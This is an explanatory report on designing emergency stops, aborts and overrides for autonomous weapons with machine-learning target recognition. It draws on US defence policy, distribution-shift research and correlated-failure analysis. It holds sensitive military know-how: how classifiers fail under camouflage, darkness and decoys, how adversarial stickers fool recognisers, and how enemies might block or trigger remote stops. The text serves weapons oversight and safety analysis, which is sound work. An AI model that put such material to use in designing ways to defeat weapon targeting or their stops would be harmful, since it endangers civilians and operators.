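# Emergency stops and overrides for autonomous weapons that use machine learning: choosing their number, type and placement

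## What an autonomous weapon is and what it means to stop one

An autonomous weapon is one that, once a person has activated it, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Armed forces have used such weapons for decades. Most defend ships, bases and vehicles against incoming fire when a human would react too slowly. Others are loitering munitions, drones with a built-in warhead that circle over an area, search it, and dive onto what they find. Some newer designs recognise their targets with software trained on example images, which can go wrong in ways its developers did not foresee. Because nobody can undo an attack on the wrong target, developers build in emergency stops and overrides that let a person or a second machine end an attack or disable the weapon.

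### The steps of an attack

Most attacks by such weapons pass through the same six steps. An invented loitering munition, sent out to attack armoured vehicles, would go through them like this:

1. Detect. The camera picks up something that stands out from its surroundings, say a warm, box-shaped object on a road.
2. Classify. Software assigns the object to a category, such as "armoured vehicle" or "truck", usually with a score for how well it fits.
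3. Select. The software, or a person, picks out this object as the one to attack.
4. Arm. The fuze moves from a safe condition to one in which the warhead can detonate.
5. Fire or dive. A gun would fire at this point; the munition tips over and steers itself down.
6. Effect. The warhead detonates.

Real attacks don't always follow these steps in strict order. A ship's gun may be armed for hours before its radar detects anything, and a munition may keep tracking and reclassifying its target all the way down. An engagement is one use of force against one target, from selection to effect. An error in either of the two sensing steps before the engagement affects every later step.

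The six steps also need not all run inside the weapon. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue in *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, that software which merges sensor feeds and assigns targets to many drones at once should count as an autonomous weapon once it can select and attack targets without an operator. Whether or not lawyers accept that, the software matters to anyone designing a stop, because disarming one drone achieves little if the software then assigns the same wrong target to another.

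### Where the human stands

Human involvement in this sequence is usually described in three ways. With a human "in the loop", the weapon waits for a person to approve each attack. With a human "on the loop", the weapon proceeds by itself while a person watches and can intervene to stop it. With a human "out of the loop", nobody takes part after launch, and the only human influence is the limits that commanders set beforehand on area, duration and kinds of target.

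The arrangements differ most when the operator does nothing. A weapon that needs approval then does not attack, whereas a supervised weapon goes ahead. An enemy who jams the radio link therefore prevents the first from attacking but leaves the second to attack unsupervised, unless the designers have provided for loss of the link.

Autonomous weapons have no internationally agreed definition. Much of the debate borrows its terms from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US policy better known as Directive 3000.09, which classifies weapons by whether an operator or the weapon selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to attack only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A fire-and-forget missile is semi-autonomous because a human chooses its target, although it steers itself there. An autonomous weapon,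 once activated, can select and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operator can step in and end engagements before the damage becomes unacceptable, including when the weapon has failed.

That last definition includes a timing condition. A weapon whose stop button works only after the damage has happened is not operator-supervised in this sense, even if the manufacturer calls it that.

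Sources differ on whether a weapon supervised by a human counts as autonomous. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, uses "autonomous" for weapons with a human out of the loop and contrasts them with supervised weapons. The Department of Defense counts supervised weapons as autonomous too. The wider sense is better for designing stops, because a supervised weapon attacks on its own whenever its supervisor is distracted, slow or cut off from it.

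The border between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons can also be hard to draw. The Department of Defense accepts a particular formation of enemy tanks as a "specific target group" but not a general class, such as every tank of a given model. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to seek cover. If the drones now hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, it is unclear whether a human still selected those targets. A human approved the attack before the tanks scattered, and a stop may be the only remaining way for a human to act on what has changed since.

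The same hardware could run as an autonomous or a semi-autonomous weapon, depending on its settings and standing orders. Anduril, a US arms company, has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator "on the loop", who can intervene while the drone runs the whole mission. Yet in a 2023 interview that Just Security cites, the company's chief executive described an operator who makes the final call on every attack. Anyone assessing the weapon's stops should ask whether the settings enforce the operator's approval or only an order requires it. If only an order does, the approval step disappears once someone changes or ignores the order.

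The Defense Department's directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and sets out a review procedure for weapons that select targets with no operator involved. The Congressional Research Service states that US policy does not prohibit such weapons. Yet a Defense Department official told reporters, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", which is a stricter standard than the text sets.

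Under the US definition, weapons that need no human after launch already exist. The Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition that seeks out and destroys radar transmitters, has arguably met that definition since the early 1990s. A more recent case is the V2U, a Russian drone deployed in February 2025, which can find, select and attack targets without an operator, according to Ukrainian intelligence cited by Just Security. In a CSIS paper, Bondar and Mande write that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone and that Russia has only come closest, although the same paper later describes Russia as already fielding fully autonomous systems. Much of the disagreement is about definitions, since Bondar and Mande have in mind a machine that takes a goal, plans its own route, navigates without satellites and chooses how to strike. For stops, what matters is whether a weapon can kill someone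 whom no human selected, and a weapon can do that with far less autonomy than they describe.

All these definitions date from January 2023. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days of June 5, 2026, and annual reviews after that. Anyone applying the definitions should first check for a newer edition.

### Learned components and hand-written rules

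A learned component is a part whose behaviour developers fitted to data by machine learning instead of writing it out as rules. The standard example is an image classifier. Its developers show it many thousands of labelled pictures and adjust its internal numbers until its answers match the labels. They never write down how to recognise a tank, and nobody can tell just by reading the finished classifier what it will do with a picture unlike the ones in its training.

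In a weapon, learned components mostly detect and classify objects. They may also rank possible targets, which is part of selection, and keep the target in view during the dive. Conventional electronics and fuzes usually still handle arming and firing, so a typical design would combine learned and conventional parts. In the invented munition, a learned classifier produces a score, and a hand-written rule permits an attack only if the score exceeds a threshold and the object lies inside the permitted area. The rule is easy to inspect, but it depends on the classifier's score, so it will permit an attack on a tractor inside the area if the classifier scores the tractor above the threshold.

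Many autonomous weapons contain no learned component. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that has defended warships since about 1980, picks out threats by comparing the speed and course of a radar track with fixed criteria. In *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) traced target-recognition software back to the 1970s and judged machine learning in weapons to be still experimental. The autonomous weapons in service at that time must therefore have run mostly on rules and target descriptions written by engineers. Garamone (2023) reported in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that, when the Pentagon reissued its directive on autonomy in weapon systems, an official stressed that not all autonomous weapons would use AI.

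The situation has changed since 2017. By mid-2026, AI-based automatic target recognition had become routine on drones in Ukraine, according to CSIS. Weapons that follow written rules also attack the wrong things and need stops too. But an engineer can list in advance the conditions that will trigger a written rule and design the stop around that list, whereas any such list for a learned component will be incomplete.

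### The vocabulary of stops

A stop is meant to prevent what the Department of Defense calls an unintended engagement, which is a use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, including excessive damage to bystanders. The department also defines failure broadly, to include software errors, human mistakes, jamming, decoys and surprises on the battlefield. It adds that reducing failures does not mean reaching the lowest possible risk by never attacking. This matters to designers of stops because a stop that triggers constantly would prevent harm but make the weapon useless.

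The directive is less helpful on stops because its glossary doesn't define "override", "terminate", "disengage" or "deactivate", though the directive uses all four. The definitions below distinguish them, and all the examples are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Any means of ending or preventing an engagement, whether a person or a machine triggers it | A timer blocks all attacks once the permitted flight time has run out |
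| Abort | A stop that ends one engagement and leaves the weapon working | The munition pulls out of its dive and goes back to searching |
| Manual override | A person replaces the machine's decision with their own, by a veto or by taking control | The operator takes over the steering and turns the munition away from a tractor |
| Deactivation | A stop that leaves the weapon unable to attack until a person restores it, or for good | A coded signal permanently disables the fuze |
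| Safe state | The condition in which the weapon should end up after a stop, which depends on where it is | Over open sea, disarmed and in the water; over a town, disarmed and flying on to empty ground |
| Point of no return | The last moment at which a given stop can still prevent the harm | For a gun, the moment the round leaves the barrel |

Some of these terms overlap. An operator who vetoes a single attack performs both a manual override and an abort, because "manual override" describes who made the decision, while "abort" and "deactivation" describe what the weapon can still do afterwards.

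Each stop has its own point of no return. Steering the diving munition away takes some seconds, so it has to begin while the munition is still fairly high. Disabling the fuze may work until just before impact, although the airframe will still hit whatever is underneath it.

A stop is also only half of what people mean by control. The White House memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action. An operator who can abort an attack but cannot see what the munition is diving at meets only the second part of that definition.

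### Why the factory button is an imperfect model

Most people know the emergency stop from factories, where it is a red button on a yellow background within arm's reach of the machine. Pressing it stops the dangerous motion, either by cutting the power at once or by braking first, and the machine cannot restart until someone resets the button. Much of this applies to weapons. A stop should be simple, work even when the main controller malfunctions, and stay in force until a human lifts it.

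But the factory button works because the worker stands next to the press and sees the trapped sleeve, and because a press without power stands still. The operator of a loitering munition may be many kilometres away, with video that arrives late or not at all, and the stop command has to travel back over the same kind of link. Distance, terrain, electronic warfare and the curvature of the Earth can each cut that link, as CSIS points out for today's remotely piloted drones. If the munition loses power, it falls with its warhead onto whatever is below.

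An enemy has two reasons to interfere with a weapon's emergency stop, a threat that factory stops don't normally face. Blocking the stop may let a malfunctioning weapon harm civilians or the forces that launched it, while triggering it takes a working weapon out of the fight. Every remote stop is a way to disable the weapon from outside, and the White House wants contracts or other safeguards to ensure that no adversary or company can disable a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. A weapon's stop therefore needs protection against misuse, but each added code or check is one more thing that can fail when the operator needs it.

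Stopping a factory press loses some production, but stopping a weapon can get people killed. Boulanin and Verbruggen found that most weapons able to find and attack targets autonomously were defensive, and that their users let them fire autonomously only when there was too little time for a human to respond. If a defensive gun shuts down in error while a missile is approaching, the crew it protects may die. By contrast, unnecessarily aborting a loitering munition sent against a distant vehicle usually wastes the munition and perhaps the opportunity to strike. Stopping when in doubt is therefore a sound rule for the press and usually for the munition, but it can be deadly with the gun.

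Weapons also differ from industrial presses in the harm they do. A press can cause irreversible injury, but only as a by-product of its work, and during most of its running time a late stop does no harm. A weapon's whole function is to destroy. A stop can prevent that destruction only if it comes before the engagement's point of no return. After the weapon has taken effect, a stop can only prevent the next engagement.

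### Three design questions

Whoever specifies the stops for an autonomous weapon must decide what type to use, where in the system to put them, and how many to include. The right choices depend on the deployment, so it has to be analyzed first.

The number and type of stops a weapon needs depend on where and how it is used. Suppose two units receive the same munition. One uses it against warships on the open sea, with a clear radio link. A remote command from the operator will probably get through, and a deactivated munition can safely drop into the water. The other unit uses it at the edge of a town where the enemy jams every frequency. A remote command may never arrive, so at least one stop has to work on board without any link, and deactivation could drop a warhead through a roof. Adding an independent stop makes it less likely that all of them fail when needed, but the extra stop can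 also trigger when nothing is wrong. Near the town, that protection may justify losing a few munitions. On a gun that is a ship's last defence against a missile, the extra stop might put more people in danger than it saves.

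## Why learned components fail outside their training

Nobody can list in advance all the conditions in which a learned component will fail, because of how developers train it.

### What training leaves open

During training, a formula called the loss function turns each wrong answer on a labelled picture into a penalty. A program adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until the average penalty stops falling. With *n* pictures $x_i$ and their correct labels $y_i$, the program minimises

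$$\hat{R}(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

where *f* is the classifier and ℓ the loss. Only the *n* training pictures appear in this sum. Two classifiers that agree on all of them and disagree about every vehicle under snow have the same average loss, so the data give no reason to prefer either. The classifier will still return an answer for a snow-covered vehicle. That answer will rest on whatever cues happened to separate the training pictures, and these may be the wrong ones. If the tanks in the collection mostly stood on sand and the tractors on grass, the colour of the ground sorts them about as well as the gun barrel does. Researchers call such cues shortcuts.

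The usual test of a learned component does not reveal gaps in its training data. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) describes the common practice of splitting one collection of pictures at random, training on one part and testing on the rest. The test pictures then have the same gaps as the training pictures. Accuracy measured this way carries over to real use only if the collected data resemble the data the system meets in use, and *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems* (Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter, 2022) points out that this assumption often fails.

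The same point can be put in symbols. Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença (2026), in *Generalization Under Scrutiny*, a survey of object detection under changed conditions, write $P_S$ for the distribution that the training data came from (the source) and $P_T$ for the one the detector meets in use (the target). The expected errors are

$$R_S(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_S}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big],\qquad R_T(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_T}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]$$

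The usual test estimates $R_S$, whereas a commander needs to know $R_T$. If ℓ simply counts mistakes, each expected error is an average of the error rates in different conditions, weighted by how often each condition occurs. An invented classifier shows how far the two can drift apart:

| Condition | Error rate | Share of training and test pictures | Share in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 1% | 98% | 30% |
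| Dusk | 20% | 2% | 50% |
| Snow | unknown | 0% | 20% |

The test gives 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 20%, or about 1.4%. In deployment, the first two rows contribute 0.30 × 1% + 0.50 × 20% = 10.3%. The test contains no information about snow, which could add between 0 and 20 percentage points, so the true figure lies between 10.3% and 30.3%. The classifier is the same in both columns. The test did include dusk, where the classifier is weak, but dusk made up only 2% of the test, too little for the average to reveal the weakness.

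### Where the difference comes from

The most familiar causes are changes in weather, terrain and sensors, which make the same objects look different in images. Even modern aerial detectors lose accuracy when they are used in a new region, according to *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026). *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of target recognition in radar images, describes the statistics of those images as also highly sensitive to changes in sensor, resolution and viewing angle.

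Classifiers can also fail on kinds of object that were not in their training data. Many choose from a fixed list, and one whose list contains only "armoured vehicle", "truck" and "car" has no correct label for a combine harvester. Objects also change during a war. Colijn and Podar give the example of new uniforms, which a classifier trained on the old ones may not assign to the right side.

Moving a weapon can increase the share of its classifier's flags that are wrong, even if only the proportion of military to civilian vehicles changes. Suppose a classifier flags 95% of military vehicles as military and wrongly flags 2% of civilian ones. At the front, where 500 of 1,000 vehicles are military, it flags 475 military vehicles and 10 civilian ones, so about 2% of its flags are wrong. On a road far behind the front, where 10 of 1,000 vehicles are military, it flags nine or ten military vehicles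 and about 20 civilian ones. About two thirds of its flags are now wrong, although it classifies each kind of vehicle as accurately as before.

Enemies also create differences on purpose. *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes research in which a few small stickers on a stop sign made an image recogniser label it a speed limit sign. The ICRC adds that most people on a city street are not trying to fool the software, but in war the user has to assume that the adversary always is. Most military deception is cruder, such as netting, branches and decoys, and much of it predates machine learning. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times (2026) that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets "because they are all still camouflaged". According to Euromaidan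 Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026), a Ukrainian ministry says its software can tell decoys from real equipment by shape, surface texture and heat, and Russian forces are looking for ways to counter it.

The last cause is learning that continues in the field. Most developers freeze a model before release, but some models keep adjusting to new data. The ICRC gives the example of a chatbot that users quickly led into making extremist remarks. If a weapon kept learning, the model choosing targets in the third week would differ from the one that passed the tests, and an enemy who controls what the sensors pick up could influence how it changes.

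### Two recent experiments

The experiment closest to a weapon comes from the Dutch defence research institute TNO. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage. They then tested it on real photographs of seven of those types, 190 without camouflage and 303 with it. Mean average precision, which measures both correct labelling and accurate box placement on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 86.6 without camouflage to 56.8 with it. The score was lowest with foliage, at 54.1, and was 75.4 with multi-spectral camouflage, which changes the surface more than the outline.

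The vehicles in these pictures were mostly close and clearly visible, so the detector usually found them but failed to tell them apart. The task is harder for a munition looking down from a distance. On the other hand, all 15 types were military, and much of the drop may come from confusing one armoured vehicle with another. The result does not show how often the detector would mistake a civilian vehicle, such as a tractor, for a howitzer.

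Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026), in *AegisBench*, trained three detectors of quite different design to find people in two collections of aerial search-and-rescue images. They fixed each detector's score threshold on clean images, as a user in the field would have to, then degraded the test images with simulated smoke, dust, rain, glare, blur and darkness, among other conditions, at three strengths each. On clean images the detectors found between 75% and 89% of the people. Heavy rain had little effect on one collection, where the best detector still found 86%. But when the simulation cut the light to about a twentieth, roughly a dim dusk, all three detectors missed all 337 people in one collection and all 1,097 in the other.

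Because simulated darkness differs from real night, the researchers also ran one of the detectors on 300 real night photographs from drones. It found 2 of 759 people. Darkness may be only part of the explanation, since the photographs showed lit city streets, unlike anything in the detector's training. That is little reassurance for weapons, because a munition over an unfamiliar town at night would face both darkness and unfamiliar surroundings.

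### High scores on wrong answers

One might hope that a classifier's score would drop whenever it is out of its depth, so that a threshold could do the work of a stop. How the score is computed shows why this often fails. Many classifiers give each class a raw score $z_k$ and convert the raw scores into something like probabilities with the softmax formula:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

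If an object gets raw scores of 4 for "tank", 1 for "truck" and 0 for "tractor", the formula gives "tank" 94%. An object that resembles none of the three might get raw scores of −4, −7 and −8. The formula would again give "tank" 94%, because only the differences between raw scores matter. A high percentage therefore means that "tank" fits much better than the other entries on the list, but not necessarily that it fits well.

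Developers can check a classifier's confidence scores against its results and adjust them. A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the answers it scores at 90% are right. But developers usually adjust the scores using data similar to the training data, and *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier work in which calibration got worse under changed conditions even where accuracy partly held up. Better calibration would not fully solve the problem either. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an experiment with street scenes in which recalibration improved the detector's scores, but fog still made it less accurate at locating objects.

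*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a 2021 article in Defense One, describes a US Air Force test of an experimental target recogniser. The recogniser had worked well on data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at an oblique angle. When testers gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost straight above, it was right about 25% of the time, but its confidence was 90%. Major General Daniel Simpson, who described the test, gave only round figures, and because the sensor, angle and number of missiles all changed together, the figures don't show which change caused the errors. The software is also five years old. Even so, a rule that allowed attacks at 85% confidence or above would probably have let most of those errors through, and raising the threshold mainly removes doubtful cases of the kind the developers already know.

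### Errors without warning

A detector working outside its training conditions still produces output in the usual format, so its failure is harder to notice than that of a camera with a cut cable, which shows a black picture. In the *AegisBench* experiments, the typical failure was a person with no box, while the remaining boxes mostly stayed on the right person. An operator who sees a frame without boxes therefore cannot tell whether nobody is there or the detector has stopped working in that light.

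*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* also reports that a detector trained on one set of street scenes and tested on another erred mostly by missing objects. Detectors miss objects partly because of how they are built. Many first propose regions that might contain something and then classify each region. Deshmukh and colleagues stress that if the first step proposes no region for an object, no improvement to the second step can recover it.

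A missed target is harmless because the munition does not attack, but a missed person can lead to an attack. Suppose the invented munition has a second rule that forbids an attack when people are near the target, and it uses a learned detector to look for them. If the detector misses everyone there, the rule permits the attack. Conditions can also cause more false alarms. Under strong simulated glare, one of Vinaykumar and Kamasani's detectors went from 33 false alarms to 655 on the same set of pictures.

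Human supervisors do not always catch a system's mistakes. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* describes how a US Patriot battery in the Iraq war classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile in 2003. The crew accepted the classification and fired, killing both airmen. An inquiry blamed a combination of causes, including how the system classified targets and the rules for firing. The Patriot classified targets using written criteria, so wrong labels that look right are not unique to machine learning.

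The warning therefore has to come from something other than the classifier's ordinary output. Some conditions are easy to measure directly. An aircraft can carry a light sensor, as Vinaykumar and Kamasani suggest, and stop relying on its detector below a certain brightness. For conditions nobody has listed, *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) considers software that compares incoming images with the training data during flight. How quickly this software reacts matters as well as its accuracy.

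### One model in forty weapons

Suppose a commander launches 40 of the hypothetical munitions. Each makes one attack, with a 1% chance, estimated from tests, of hitting the wrong target. The expected number of wrong attacks is 40 × 0.01 = 0.4. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%, and the chance that all 40 go wrong is negligible.

All 40 run the same model, however. Suppose its 1% consists of a single blind spot, say a type of farm vehicle under snow that it labels as armour, and that one mission in a hundred takes place where such vehicles are the only ones about. The average over many missions is still 0.4 wrong attacks, but the errors now arrive all together:

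| | Independent errors | One shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Average wrong attacks per mission | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Missions with no wrong attack | 67% | 99% |
| Missions with 40 wrong attacks | practically none | 1% |
| Expected wrong attacks once the blind spot is met | – | 40 |

The weapons with the blind spot would look better in trials, because a hundred trial missions would most likely include no more than one bad mission.

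Real fleets fall somewhere between the two columns. Forty munitions approach from different sides and heights, and a vehicle that looks like armour from the north may look like a tractor from the south. So 40 is the worst case. But dusk falls on all of them at once, and a modest correlation is enough to undo most of the benefit of numbers. If *n* weapons have errors with an average correlation ρ, they behave in this respect like

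$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. For 40 weapons a correlation of 0.05 gives about 14, and a correlation of 0.5 gives about 2.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) used this formula in *Different Models, Shared Failures*, a study of software that outlines organs and tumours in medical images. Models built on the same pretrained network, or on close relatives of it, did well and badly on largely the same images, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.96. Groups of four different networks were statistically equivalent to only 1.6 to 2.9 independent models. In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) found that 17 models that answer questions about pictures were equivalent to about three independent ones. Neither study involved weapons, but both suggest that an army buying munitions from two manufacturers should ask whether the manufacturers started from the same public model.

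A second munition sent to confirm the first one's target is also a weaker check than it appears if both use the same model, because they can make the same mistake. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) analyses the civilian version of this problem, in which several banks use one model, so an applicant rejected by one is rejected by all.

An operator who can abort only one attack at a time might cope with an occasional error among 40 weapons, but not with a shared error that affects all 40 within a minute. At least one stop therefore has to reach the whole fleet. That stop also has to work without the classifier, because a stop that relies on the faulty component will fail along with it.

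### Whether more data and testing remove the problem

Developers reasonably attribute these failures to small models and limited data, though the history of the field only partly supports them. Models did badly on ImageNet-C, a test set of ordinary photographs with added blur, noise, fog and similar damage, when it was published in 2019, but recent models do well on it. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) suspected that this was because huge collections of web images already contain blurred and noisy pictures, so the test no longer lay outside the training. They created six distortions that hardly occur on the web and tested 58 models on them. One large model scored 99.8% on clean pictures, but 45.2% on pictures rebuilt as mosaics and 24.6% on pictures covered with stickers.

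Yet the best models matched or beat the best of 19 human participants on the same distorted pictures. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* cites work finding that larger models and larger training datasets also tend to improve both accuracy and calibration when conditions change. So the claim that machine vision fails on unfamiliar pictures while humans cope is out of date. But the models made different mistakes from the humans. Asking "would I be fooled by this?" therefore tells an operator little about when the weapon will be fooled. The largest models also may not fit on a munition's onboard computer.

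Training data is harder to get for weapons than for most products. A car company can film more pedestrians, but a weapons developer can't easily obtain pictures of an enemy's missile launchers from every angle. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) notes that even in civilian drone detection, collecting and labelling images across seasons and bad weather is so costly that existing datasets have gaps.

Artificial pictures can fill some of the gaps in training data. When Stein and colleagues used an image generator to paint camouflage onto their training photographs, the score on camouflaged vehicles rose from 56.8 to 69.9, with no loss on uncamouflaged ones. This recovered a little under half of the drop caused by camouflage. The method worked best for foliage and netting, which the generator could already draw. It brought no gain for multi-spectral camouflage until they trained the generator on 14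 pairs of pictures of it, so they had to know about that camouflage in advance. Vinaykumar and Kamasani tried a similar approach for darkness, giving their detectors extra training on moderately darkened pictures. The detectors then found 6% to 19% of the people at the darkest level, where they had previously found none. On the real night photographs, the detector tested earlier found 4 of 759 people after the extra training, up from 2.

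The ICRC points out that nobody can test every possible input, or even know what share of them a test has covered. The categories used in a test also limit what it can show. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) evaluates civilian-trained detectors on new military images but merges tanks, trucks, cars and buses into one class, "vehicle". This is reasonable for comparing detectors, but a good result would not show whether a detector can tell a bus from a tank.

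Tests are much more useful when testers report results by condition. The Pentagon's Maven system, which helps analysts find targets in images, identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts, but its rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Air Force Times takes these figures from a 2024 report, and the software may well have improved since. Designers of the stops can use the bad-weather figure to identify conditions in which the weapon should not attack on the software's judgement. Testers cannot supply such a figure for conditions they did not think of, or for camouflage that the enemy introduces after the tests.

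## What laws and military policies require

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Any obligation for a military to be able to stop one comes from the general law of war, which covers all weapons, or from the military's own policy.

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not a military one or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. That condition is a problem with autonomous weapons. If the invented munition dives at a tractor that its classifier has labelled as armour, and nobody is watching the video, the mistake is not apparent to anyone. Neither the United States nor Turkey has joined the protocol, so customary law decides how far the rule binds them. The rule doesn't specify what equipment an attacker needs in order to obey it, but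 military policies are more specific.

### Clauses on stopping in the US directive

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including guided munitions that can select targets. It leaves out mines, cyber weapons and munitions that an operator steers by hand. Its requirements for stops are scattered over several paragraphs:

| Clause | What it requires | What it leaves open |
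|---|---|---|
| Operating limits | The weapon completes engagements within the time, area and other constraints that commanders and operators intend. If it can't, it ends the engagement or gets operator input before continuing | Attacks on the wrong target inside the limits |
| Operator's controls | Clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate functions, and feedback on the weapon's status | How fast deactivation works, and whether it works after launch |
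| "Governable" principle | An ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that behave in unintended ways | Who or what does the detecting |
| Definition of an operator-supervised weapon | An operator can end engagements before the damage becomes unacceptable, even after a failure | Weapons outside this category |
| Protection | Safeguards against tampering and cyberattack that match the harm an intruder could do | Which parts of the stop need them |

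The clause on operating limits comes closest to requiring an automatic stop. When the radio link is down, the weapon cannot get input from an operator, so it has to end the attack by itself. It therefore needs a clock and a way to determine its position that still works if an enemy fakes satellite signals.

Yet the same clause does little to prevent errors when a classifier meets conditions it wasn't trained on. A munition that mistakes a tractor for a target and dives at it is still within its limits if the tractor is inside the permitted area and the munition has flight time left. Commanders can narrow this gap because the clause also covers "other relevant environmental and operational constraints". For example, if they forbid attacks below a certain light level, fading light at dusk becomes a reason to stop.

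A designer could meet the wording of the requirement for deactivation procedures with a menu that works only before launch. The "governable" principle, one of five ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon adopted in 2020, goes further because it covers systems already deployed. It also calls for an ability to detect problems. A classifier often gives no sign that it is failing, so either an operator with enough information to notice or a separate monitor has to detect the failure. The principle applies only to AI, so a weapon that runs entirely on hand-written rules may fall outside it.

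The governable principle can be read as requiring that a human be able to stop every autonomous weapon in flight, but it does not specify who must disengage the weapon. The directive expressly requires a human who can end an attack in time only for operator-supervised weapons.

The standard a stop has to meet follows from the directive's definition of failure. Designers must reduce the probability and consequences of unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". Suppose, with invented figures, that one stop prevents 99 of 100 wrong attacks but also aborts 30 of 100 correct ones, while another prevents 95 wrong attacks and aborts only 2 correct ones. This is a realistic choice, and under the directive the first stop is not automatically the better one, even though it prevents more wrong attacks. The directive does not put a number on "acceptable". It says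 the under secretary for research and engineering must oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, so any such numbers would have to be in other documents.

### Weapons that skip senior review

Three senior Pentagon officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it before it enters service. Before development, the officials check that the design will end an engagement, or consult an operator, when the weapon cannot stay within its limits. Before the weapon enters service, they check that operators have clear procedures for deactivating its functions.

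Some operator-supervised weapons are exempt from the senior officials' review. To qualify, a weapon must attack only materiel (equipment, not people). It must also either defend bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against attacks that come too fast or in too great a number, or defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations. The programme must document that the intended use fits the exemption. Exempt weapons still go through ordinary procurement and legal review, and the design clauses in the table still apply to them, but the senior officials do not examine whether the operator could step in before the damage is done.

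The exemption gives manufacturers a reason to fit a stop and call the weapon supervised. It also applies the lighter procedure to weapons whose operators have the least time to decide. The exemption has a reasonable justification, because anti-missile guns mostly destroy missiles, and a long approval process could leave a crew unprotected. But it is restricted only to materiel targets, and these can have people inside. In 2003, a Patriot crew killed two British airmen after mistaking their aircraft for a missile.

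This exemption would not cover the invented munition, because it is sent to attack vehicles, not to defend anything. The munition could avoid the senior review only as a semi-autonomous weapon, which means that an operator chooses each target or group of targets and the weapon has no mode intended to let it select targets on its own. A weapon whose software could select targets can arguably still count as semi-autonomous if the developer intends it to be used only with an operator's selection.

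An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from what the officials approved. Moving the munition from desert to snow could require one. The directive does not specify how much retraining of a classifier counts as a substantial difference. It also requires that developers be able to reprogram a weapon quickly to correct unintended behaviour. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, but the waiver does not cover the design clauses.

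### The revised directive and the 2027 defence bill

In its June memorandum, NSPM-11, the White House ordered an update of the directive by September 3, 2026. The government had not published it by late September, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), a dispatch from China's Xinhua news agency that relays reporting by the Washington Post. Designers therefore have only the 2023 clauses to work from and should expect some of them to change.

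Changing a definition could matter as much as adding a clause about stops. Just Security urges the Pentagon to clarify how narrow a "specific target group" must be. If the Pentagon loosened the term to include, say, every tank in a valley, a munition that hunts for tanks there would count as semi-autonomous and no longer need senior review, even though the munition and its stops had not changed.

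Congress may put requirements of its own into law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027, the annual defence policy bill. As Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) summarises the draft, autonomous weapons would have to:

- allow human operators to supervise them
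- include methods for intervention or termination
- include fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control
- give their controllers adequate monitoring data
- keep records of the data and logic behind target selection.

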